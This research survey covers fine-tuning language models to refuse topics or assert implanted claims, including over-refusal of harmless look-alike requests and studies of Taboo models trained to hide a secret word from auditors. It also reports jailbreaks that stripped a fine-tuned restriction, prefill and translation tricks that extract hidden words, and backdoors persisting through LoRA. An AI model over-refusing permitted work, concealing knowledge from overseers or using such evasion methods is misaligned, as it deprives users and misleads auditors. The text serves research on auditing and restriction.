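# Teaching language models taboo topics and contested facts by fine-tuning: how far the restrictions reach and how long they last

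## What it means to restrict a topic or teach a claim

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers can use it to make a model avoid a subject, or assert a particular claim whenever the subject comes up. A *restriction* is a trained tendency to avoid a subject or to give only a prescribed answer on it. An *implanted claim* is a statement, usually false, that researchers train a model to assert. Chinese developers restrict political subjects in models that anyone can download, and nearly every developer restricts help with weapons. Safety researchers implant falsehoods to find out how far training can control what a model treats as true.

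Fine-tuning can easily make a model give the intended answer to a target question. But the same model may give its old answer when someone asks in Spanish, refuse harmless questions that share a word with the forbidden ones, or return to its old behaviour after a little more training.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the network learns its abilities from data rather than from rules written by people.

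Pretraining comes first and is by far the larger stage. The developer trains the network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. The network learns facts, languages and rival opinions at this stage.

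Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In its simplest form, the developer writes prompts and the replies the model should give, and training makes those replies more likely. To restrict a topic, the developer uses refusals or a set statement as the replies. Another form trains the model to give replies preferred by human raters or by a model used in their place. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers train the model on many machine-written texts that all treat a chosen claim as true.

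None of these methods defines the subject. The model gets examples, and the resulting weight changes determine where the boundary falls. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, to this reliance on examples, because developers want the model to generalise from a handful of demonstrated refusals and it generalises too far.

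Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a matrix of weights W, LoRA substitutes

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling number. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At a "rank" of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which comes to 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the original. At rank 1 the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, needs only about 3 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. A restriction on one subject should usually fit. And since the original weights stay as they were, anyone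 who can take the adapter off has the old model back, knowledge included.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Take a question close to one that Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, put to Chinese models: which symbols do people in China use to remember the events of 4 June 1989 in Tiananmen Square? Their answer key includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of "Tank Man". A model can fail to supply these in four ways. (The replies that follow are made up.)

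The model can refuse, saying explicitly that it will not discuss the matter. It can deflect by talking about the square's architecture or China's progress since the 1980s. It can state a falsehood, for instance that no such symbols exist because nobody marks the date. Or it may not know the answer because its pretraining text had little or nothing on the subject, and then it might say so or guess.

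A model's reply does not reliably show whether the model lacks knowledge or is restricted. A model that lacks the knowledge can guess the same falsehood that a restricted model has learned to give, and a restricted model can say it doesn't know. Some scoring schemes merge the two cases. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for example, counts "I don't know" as complete refusal. Asking again helps to tell them apart. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly gave falsehoods about the Uyghurs and the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. Specific correct details are hard to produce by luck, so the knowledge must still be there. Repeated failure to answer correctly is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, since a different question may draw it out.

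Counting refusals alone can miss most of a restriction. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, gathered about 10,030 prompts that drew a censored reply from DeepSeek's R1 model. Only 2.7% of those replies were explicit refusals, and the rest recited a set position. Explicit refusals are much more common with ordinary safety training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent harmful requests to 16 models and found that 90% of the non-compliant replies were explicit about not complying. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models shifted from refusal towards deflection when the requests were in Chinese, so counting only refusals would make the restriction look looser.

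### Contested claims and false ones

"Gravity follows an inverse cube law" is false, and anyone can check this in a physics textbook. "Taiwan is part of China" is contested, because governments disagree about whether it is true and partly about what would make it true. The Tiananmen question is a third kind, since it concerns documented facts that a government suppresses.

Laboratory work has mostly used plainly false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sorted the claims they implanted by how hard they should be for a model to accept. These ranged from invented news after the model's training data ends, through believable falsehoods about recent events and subtle technical errors, to "egregious" claims like the law of gravity above. They studied isolated factual claims and left out normative beliefs, among other things. The most absurd claims held least well.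 A contested claim contradicts no basic knowledge, so it might take hold easily, but that is an extrapolation from their results.

Evidence on contested claims comes mainly from deployed political models such as R1. Outsiders who study a finished commercial model cannot compare it with the untouched model, as a laboratory can. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which stage of development produced the behaviour they measured.

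Contested claims are also harder to score than false ones. For a false claim, the researcher checks whether the model gives the false answer or the true one. A contested claim has no answer key, so it makes sense to measure whether the model presents one side as settled or reports that a dispute exists. Scoring suppressed facts does require an answer key. Casademunt and colleagues built theirs from 20 replies per question by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had another model verify them. This method seems safe for names and dates, but for statements about why a government did something, the key may reflect GPT-4.1-mini's biases.

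### Reach takes two measurements

A restriction's reach has two measures. Coverage is how often the effect appears when the subject comes up, in any wording, language or task, and spillover is how often it appears when the subject doesn't come up.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes two versions of an assistant to refuse questions about cryptocurrency and tests each on 200 prompts of each type. All the figures here are invented.

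| Test prompts (invented figures) | Should the model refuse? | Version A refuses | Version B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in English | Yes | 98% | 97% |
| Same questions, without the usual keywords | Yes | 94% | 31% |
| Same questions in Spanish | Yes | 95% | 24% |
| Neighbouring subjects (share trading, passwords) | No | 62% | 2% |
| Unrelated subjects | No | 3% | 0% |

Version A has excellent coverage, about 96% over the first three rows, but bad spillover. Version B has almost no spillover, but it has learned little more than a list of English keywords. The two would score the same on a test made only of direct questions.

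Spillover matters more than the percentages suggest, because most of what users ask lies outside any one subject. If 10,000 prompts include 100 on cryptocurrency and 500 on neighbouring subjects, Version A correctly refuses about 96 and wrongly refuses about 592, so about six in seven of its refusals are mistakes.

Chinese regulation includes a test of both whether models refuse forbidden questions and whether they answer legitimate ones. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, directs providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a forbidden set and at most 5% of those in a legitimate set to pass.

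For an implanted claim, coverage means that the claim shows up in the model's output on tasks that don't mention it. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and checked what temperature the code set.

### Durability, and where a restriction sits

Durability under pressure is how well the training holds up within a single conversation, with the weights unchanged. The user argues, rewords the request, or tells the model that its training was wrong. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against each implanted claim over four turns. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search with up to 64 attempts at each refused request. In their preliminary results, the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around.

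To test durability under further training, researchers train the model again, on unrelated material or on material chosen to undo the effect, and check whether the effect remains. An effect could plausibly pass the conversational test and fail this one, since arguing with a model doesn't change its weights as further training does. Siddiqui and colleagues give a reason to doubt the durability of restrictions in particular. They say that training on example behaviour mostly suppresses a capability without removing it, so later training could bring it back.

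Whether a trained behaviour survives later training also depends on the method of that training. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a hidden trigger, often survive later LoRA training, while full fine-tuning overwrites more of them. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes the same tendency for ordinary knowledge, though some is still lost. A finding that a behaviour survived further training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type and amount of training.

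A company that runs a model as a web service can restrict it with a filter that blocks requests or replies, without changing the model itself. The filter applies only to that company's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, so a tester can check whether a restriction is in the weights by running the model on a private machine and asking about the restricted topic. Naseh and colleagues did this with R1 and found the political restrictions still in place. However, the owner of a downloaded copy can retrain it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove.

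Someone using a model through a web service often cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself withheld an answer, unless the service returns an error. Li and colleagues excluded these errors, which made up 2% of cases, while Liu and colleagues counted them as refusals. The two methods would give different refusal rates for the same service.

### How researchers score the answers

Models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Casademunt and colleagues therefore took ten replies per question and checked, fact by fact, whether each reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted the answer key. Ten replies are still a small sample. If a model gives the right answer one time in ten, a single reply misses it 90% of the time, and ten independent replies all miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

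Reading thousands of replies by hand takes too long, so researchers give them to a second model, the judge, with a scoring guide. An older method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human readers on 90.0% of replies, and a trained classifier agreed with them on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the roughly 11% of replies on which the human readers disagreed. Those were mostly partial answers, which may be exactly what a study of a restricted topic needs to detect.

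Judges do well on coarse questions but less well on fine ones. Their agreement with human reviewers is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) scored 0.89 and 0.93 against two human reviewers when it sorted replies into helping, deflecting and refusing. It scored only 0.59 and 0.51 on whether a reply had engaged with the user's case, because it counted too many replies as engaged. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop. One of their judges identified only 6 of the 20 replies that human review had marked as nudging the user towards a more proper request.

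The result also depends on how unclear replies are counted. Slocum and colleagues exclude them, so a model that gave 40 replies in line with an implanted claim, 10 against it and 50 that could go either way would score 80%.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a sentence, rather than from its reply. Slocum and colleagues fitted one on 200 true and false general-knowledge items, then applied it to implanted claims and the facts they had replaced. If the probe classifies the implanted claim as true and the old fact as false, the training has changed more than how the model talks.

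A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that such probes may track coherence or likelihood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one if the two always coincide in its training examples, and restricted subjects are where the two differ. Probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) generalized well across five types of truth but poorly to sycophantic lies. Changing the surface form of a statement also makes probes less accurate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) began with probes that separated true from false statements almost perfectly, then added typos, scrambled the word order or translated the sentences. Separation got steadily worse, even though they fitted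 new probes to the altered sentences.

In the cake experiment and related ones, Slocum and colleagues also tried stating each false claim in the model's instructions, without any training. The standard probe classified most of these claims as true, much as it did the claims taught by training, but the model often dropped the prompted ones when challenged.

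## Training a model to refuse one concept or to answer on one subject only

Coverage and spillover are easiest to measure on a harmless subject, because a model's existing safety training doesn't interfere, as the developer's earlier training might on a subject like Taiwan. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) therefore compares several ways of making models refuse questions about ordinary concepts such as rivers.

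### Refusing one concept

Vasisht and colleagues took their concepts from YAGO, a database that sorts things by kind. They started from five broad entries (products, people, places, organisations and creative works) and followed the "is a" links down for up to six levels. At the bottom they picked up to five examples of each kind, such as the Nile for "rivers". This gave 394 concepts. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each, 20 for training and 30 for testing.

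The database fixes in advance where the restriction should end. If the restricted concept is rivers, then the Nile is a descendant, and the model should refuse questions about it too. Oceans are a sibling of rivers and water bodies are an ancestor, and the model should go on answering questions about both. The study has three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of questions about rivers that the model refuses.
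- Generalisation is the share of questions about descendants, such as the Nile, that it refuses.
- Specificity is the share of questions about siblings and ancestors, such as oceans and water bodies, that it answers.

Generalisation is a kind of coverage. Low specificity means spillover onto neighbouring subjects.

The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction to refuse the concept, and few-shot prompting adds six worked examples with reasoning. Activation steering uses one vector (a list of numbers) to detect questions about the concept and another to shift the model's activations towards refusal while it answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on 1,920 examples, a sixth of them refusals. The last method followed SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a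 model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. Only prompting was possible on the two GPT models, because the other methods need access to the weights.

These are the averages over all the models on which the researchers tried each method, worked out from their results for single models:

| Method | Abstention rate | Generalisation | Specificity | Average gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
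| Zero-shot prompting | 74.2% | 51.0% | 84.7% | 47 points |
| Few-shot prompting | 94.0% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 32 points |
| Activation steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 86.4% | 26 points |
| SFT | 86.7% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 10 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.1% | 46.1% | 85.1% | 39 points |

According to the paper's summary, models refuse the named concept 4 to 19 points more often with prompting and steering than with fine-tuning. That gap seems to depend on averaging SFT with DPO, which is much weaker. Compared with SFT alone, steering does equally well, few-shot prompting is about 7 points higher, and zero-shot prompting is 12 points lower.

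Prompting and steering drop by 21 to 26 points between the concept and its descendants, while SFT drops by 7. Some of SFT's advantage may come from its training examples, because half of the questions it trained the model to refuse were about descendants, compared with a quarter of the questions used to build the steering vector.

The gap is the easiest of these figures to misread. It is the distance between generalisation and specificity, whichever is higher, averaged over models. A model that refused half of the questions about the Nile and half of those about oceans would have a gap of zero and be useless. Vasisht and colleagues take the wide gaps of prompting and steering as a sign of over-refusal, but for steering and zero-shot prompting the gap mostly comes from refusing too little on descendants. SFT has the smallest gap and also the lowest specificity in the table. (Few-shot prompting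 drops to 67%, slightly below SFT, if one leaves out the GPT models.)

Suppose a steered model and a model trained with SFT each perform at the average and get 100 questions of each type. Each refuses 87 of the questions about rivers in general. The steered model refuses 61 about the Nile and other particular rivers, and wrongly refuses 14 about oceans and other bodies of water. The fine-tuned model refuses 79 about particular rivers and 31 about other bodies of water. Some of those 31 refusals are debatable, since Europe's inland waters, for example, are hard to discuss without mentioning rivers. Still, SFT leads the model to refuse more of the questions about particular rivers, but also about twice as many about other bodies of water.

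A model trained to refuse everything about rivers may still answer questions about the Nile. In most failures of this kind, the model knows that the narrower concept belongs to the broader one but still doesn't refuse. The researchers tested this knowledge by asking each model, true or false, whether each narrower concept belonged to the broader one. Wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the failures.

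SFT does worse on combined subjects, such as the damage that nylon production does to rivers. On the 156 that the researchers built, fine-tuned models refused 90% of the questions about narrower versions of a blocked subject, but answered only 48% of those about neighbouring subjects, which they should have kept answering.

The restrictions were also fragile. In a small test on 30 concepts, the researchers tried ten known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a refusal) on Llama 3.1 and reported the worst case. The fine-tuned model's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 0.3%, while few-shot prompting still produced refusals 67% of the time. So putting a restriction in the weights did not make it harder to get around than writing it in the instructions. Unlike unlearning, SFT was not meant to remove knowledge.

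### Answering on one subject only

A company that deploys a shopping assistant, by contrast, wants the model to answer on one subject and refuse all others, but it can't list every subject to refuse. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this kind of restriction "scoping". They took tasks from a large public collection, marked some as permitted and some as forbidden, and tested the models on kinds of task in neither group.

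The researchers compared six methods. The simplest was a system prompt with an instruction to answer only certain requests, and the other methods kept that prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to do the permitted tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to other requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of the same two replies, with the answer preferred for permitted tasks and the refusal preferred for the rest. Another method used a probe on the model's activations to allow or block each request.

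Circuit Breakers, a method first designed to block dangerous output, works on the activations directly. If r stands for the activations before training and r′ for those after it, the training minimises

‖r − r′‖² on permitted tasks, and max(0, cos(r, r′)) on forbidden ones.

The first term keeps the model's internal representations of permitted requests unchanged. The second changes its representations of forbidden requests until their cosine similarity to the original ones is zero, so the model can no longer answer those requests. The sixth method applied SFT and then Circuit Breakers.

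The clearest test of how far a restriction reaches used Mistral 7B. In one version, the model was allowed to do six kinds of text task, such as summarising and writing dialogue, and the examples of forbidden tasks were mathematics and program execution. The other version swapped the two groups. The requests not seen in training were question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

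| Method | Text permitted: refuses unseen requests | Text permitted: refuses permitted tasks | Maths permitted: refuses unseen requests | Maths permitted: refuses permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| SFT | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| DPO | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 54% | 7% | 64% | 26% |
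| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

On the kinds of task the model was trained to refuse, every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of requests, so a test limited to those tasks would have made SFT look nearly perfect. On unseen kinds of request, the first version of SFT refused only 28%, less than the system prompt did without any training. The model had learned to refuse mathematics and programming but still answered a request for a recipe. The averages cover very few kinds of task, and results vary a lot between them, so small differences in the table mean little.

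SFT did better in the second version, where the forbidden examples covered six kinds of task instead of two. The permitted tasks also changed, so this comparison alone can't show why. But Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of kinds of forbidden task while keeping sentiment analysis as the permitted task. SFT became much stronger as the variety grew, while Circuit Breakers had the advantage when variety was low. The amount of data mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from adding different kinds of forbidden request than from collecting more of the same kind.

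Circuit Breakers don't change how the model handles permitted tasks, so it still wrongly refuses as many of them as it did with the system prompt alone. Models trained with SFT did considerably better on these tasks. Results with Circuit Breakers could also vary widely after a small change in the number of training steps. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

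The two studies found different effects of DPO. Adding it to SFT lowered refusals in the study by Vasisht and colleagues, but in the scoping test, models trained with DPO refused more unseen requests than those trained with SFT. The set-ups differ in several ways, including the range of requests the model was meant to refuse, so neither result supports a general ranking of the methods. In both studies, how far SFT's refusals extended depended on the training examples. SFT worked well on descendant concepts when the examples included some, and poorly on unseen tasks when the examples covered two kinds of task.

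### Why a refusal attaches to wording

If every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse requests to hurt people, or to refuse any request containing "kill". Both rules fit the examples equally well, but they give different results when someone asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the harmless wording left in harmful training requests after the explicitly harmful words are removed. It finds that harmless queries the model wrongly refuses are closer to this leftover wording, in the model's internal activations, than harmless queries it accepts.

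Part of the over-refusal comes from the wording of the refusals used in training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. Trained on refusals with both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in the XSTest benchmark, refusing, for instance, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained on the reason alone, it answered 71%, and 80% when the reason named the particular act requested. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% in all three cases.

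Kim and Kim tested whether the stock statement ties refusal to particular words by training five models, each with the statement only on harmful requests containing one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word. The effect is clearest for "shoot", where the share answered fell from 88% to 72% while the other four models stayed at 88% or 90%. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in the models trained on the other words, so most of that drop was not due to the keyword. The 6-point fall for "kill" amounts to three questions, since there were 50 questions per word.

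A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer questions even when the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. Repeating any fixed opening seems to encourage the model to rely on surface cues. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal, the model answered 55%, still fewer than with no refusal phrase.

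Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread of refusals through the weight changes that training makes. For every example there is a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move. If two prompts have similar gradients, training on one also changes the answer to the other. For a small training step on prompt x with reply y, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly

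change in the probability of y given x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similar the gradients of the two prompts are. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and their look-alikes were very similar, and stayed so throughout training. SFT taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart, so refusal rates for both rose together.

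The proposed remedy is to train the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before teaching it to refuse. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of harmless questions answered in one large test from 59% to 85%, but safety fell from 93% to 91% and scores on some general-knowledge tests dropped by several points. Adding the same look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, to ordinary fine-tuning left the share of harmless questions answered at 59%.

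Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, got a better result with ordinary fine-tuning. Their 500 training examples included 100 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. On a hard set of such questions, the share that Llama 2 13B answered rose from 20% to 59%. They also trained with Lu and colleagues' method, which beat ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons across three models. Plain counterexamples can evidently reduce over-refusal a good deal, at least in a model that starts out refusing most such questions.

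They don't remove the problem, though, and Chen and colleagues offer a reason. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples mostly point the same way and add up. For a harmless look-alike, consider the margin

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer).

The combined gradient from the harmful examples is closer to the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the look-alike than to the one that teaches it to help. Each step on harmful examples therefore tends to raise m, even though every label in the data is correct. Chen and colleagues' own method removes the shared refusal component from the look-alikes' gradients and also trains the model to keep the two kinds of prompt apart, which raised the figure from 59% to 73%.

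They add that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them are visibly separate in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and overlap in the later ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a plot that compresses thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the model.

All of this work concerns safety refusals, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject being dangerous. A developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse questions about cryptocurrency, always with the same sentence, should expect refusals to spread to share trading for the same reasons. Training examples in which the model answers harmless questions that resemble the refused ones should limit this spread, as should refusals that name the subject.

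### Do models represent the topic or the reason?

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined whether refusal works topic by topic. If it did, a restriction on rivers might have its own place in the model. For each of 11 categories of refusal, they computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on 32 harmless prompts from its average on 32 prompts that it should decline. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, requests that lack essential information, and requests for things the model can't do, such as drawing.

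The 11 refusal directions form two groups. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between hate speech and incomplete requests is 0.42. Yet pushing the activations hard along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless questions. The reason it gave depended on the direction, such as harm and illegality for one and being only an AI for another.

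Subject alone can't explain why the directions differ, though these groups could still reflect topic if hate speech and crime share subject matter. Joad and colleagues had a language model label every prompt by subject and found 18 subjects spread across the categories. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health in 10 each.

Joad and colleagues then kept the subject of each prompt and rewrote it to invite another kind of refusal. For example, they turned a dangerous request into one that the model would decline for lack of ability. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts and used it to steer the model on 50 harmful requests. Refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites that instead invited safety-based refusals raised those from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others did not. Joad and colleagues conclude that the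 directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The first result supports this well, but the gains of four to seven replies out of 50 are slight. They also didn't run the reverse test, which would keep the reason fixed and change the topic.

None of their 11 categories was a banned topic either. The steering experiment on rivers comes closer. Vasisht and colleagues used ordinary harmful requests to build a vector that pushed models towards refusal, and it also made them refuse questions about rivers once a separate vector had detected the subject. Connecting a topic detector to a model's existing refusal behaviour can therefore make it refuse a new topic. Fine-tuning may well produce a similar arrangement, but neither study examined the internals of a model fine-tuned to refuse a single topic.

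## A model trained never to say one word

Researchers have looked inside models fine-tuned to avoid a single word rather than a whole topic. In the party game Taboo, one player describes a word without saying it and the others try to guess it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B to each describe one secret word without ever saying it. Because the researchers chose the words, they can check whether a method for uncovering hidden knowledge has found the right one.

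### Learning a word that never appears

The first set had 20 models, each with a different secret word, a common English noun such as "smile". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The user never guesses correctly, because that would put the secret word into the training data. After training, the models decline to confirm a correct guess.

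For the word "gold", the hints mention Olympic victory, wedding rings and alchemists' attempts to make it from lead. A model that infers the one word that fits these hints can better predict the rest, so training rewards inferring it. Cywiński and colleagues argue that the model must then represent the word internally, since it couldn't otherwise give coherent hints about it.

The model's activations suggest that it isn't just drawing on a memorised stock of hints. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. While the "smile" model wrote hints that never used its word, the probability of "smile" peaked in layers 30 to 37. In a later "gold" model, the logit lens also showed translations of "gold" into several languages, which memorised English hints wouldn't explain.

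That later model comes from a second study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on "gold", "moon" and "flag". Each model's training data contained 300 hint-giving conversations and 150 examples of declining to reveal the word, plus ten times as much unrelated chat. To check that a model had learned its word, the researchers asked it to pick any word and give an obvious hint. GPT-4 then scored 1,000 hints for how clearly they pointed to the trained word. The fine-tuned models scored about as well as the original model with the word in its instructions. Without the word, the original scored at or near chance.

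### How well auditors recover the word

In the first study, playing the game worked best for finding the word. A separate model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the Taboo models. Asking for the word directly never worked, and more devious prompts worked for 17.5% of the models. The logit lens ranked the word first at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models, and in its top five for 75%.

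In the second study, a small auditor model, Gemma 3 4B, had a single exchange with the Taboo model and one guess at its secret word. The auditor was told only that there was a secret word. In some trials it also received readings from the Taboo model's activations, or a further reply that the researchers had obtained by a more forceful method. Some of the readings came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features, many of which match a recognisable concept.

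| What the auditor receives | Correct after a request for a hint | Correct after a demand for the word |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42% | 1% |
| Plus logit lens tokens | 84% | 4% |
| Plus tokens most similar to the activations | 85% | 3% |
| Plus tokens from sparse autoencoder features | 85% | 3% |
| Plus written descriptions of those features | 62% | 1% |
| Plus a reply whose opening the researchers supplied | not tested | 4% |
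| Plus text the model wrote in the user's role | not tested | 7% |

Access to the activations doubled the auditor's success rate when the model was giving hints. The same readings from the original Gemma model lowered it to between 9% and 30%, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning.

When the prompt demanded the word, almost none of the methods recovered it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without internally representing the word, so its activations often contain no trace of it. The word is still stored in the weights, but these methods detect it only when the model is using it.

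When the researchers wrote the opening of its reply, the "gold" model seldom refused but usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". It still refused ordinary requests for the word in 20 other languages. Attempts to elicit the word succeeded much more often when the researchers both supplied the opening and asked for a translation. They suspect that training had also suppressed the English token "gold" but not its equivalents in other languages.

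In an earlier draft of the second study, the Taboo models were trained without the unrelated chat. Reading their activations worked unrealistically well, because training only on one word had biased the activations towards that word.

### The trace of training on unrelated text

That tilt is the subject of work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

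δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where h′ⱼ and hⱼ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models in a middle layer. If fine-tuning had changed only how a model handles questions about cakes, δ should contain little about cakes when both models are reading a random web page.

δ contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated it into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 at the most informative position were relevant to the training subject. Adding δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing also made its output resemble the training data. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. With δ added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about a cosy cat coffee.

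The tests covered 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six had learned from harmful advice, for instance on medicine or investing, which makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Six were Taboo models, for "smile", "leaf" and "gold".
- One was the cat-loving model.

An agent built on GPT-5 received the readings from δ, could ask both versions of each model five questions, and had to identify the subject of the training. It got the broad subject right for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions and no readings got it right for 39%. The Taboo models contribute little to this gap, because the guessing game comes up openly in their answers and the agent without readings did very well on them.

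Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

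If that is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it does. Adding even one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent could reliably name the subject. However, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when the web text was added.

Two later studies tried to recover the secret word from activations. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sorted activations from game transcripts into clusters and looked for ones that appeared only after fine-tuning. For 17 of 21 Taboo models, at least one new cluster had the secret word among its four closest tokens. The clusters for "book" and "song" gave only related words, such as "novels" and "musicians", and those for "rock" and "salt" gave nothing useful.

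In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to describe activations in plain English and used it to describe how each Taboo model's activations differed from those of its original. They tested 20 secret words on each of four base models, using prompts unrelated to the game. The secret word appeared in the descriptions for most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the word could be read before the model processed any question. Success varied a lot between base models but did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Some of the hits were spurious, because the descriptions often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret word was.

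### The trace in the output scores

All of these methods need the activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they calculate for every token v

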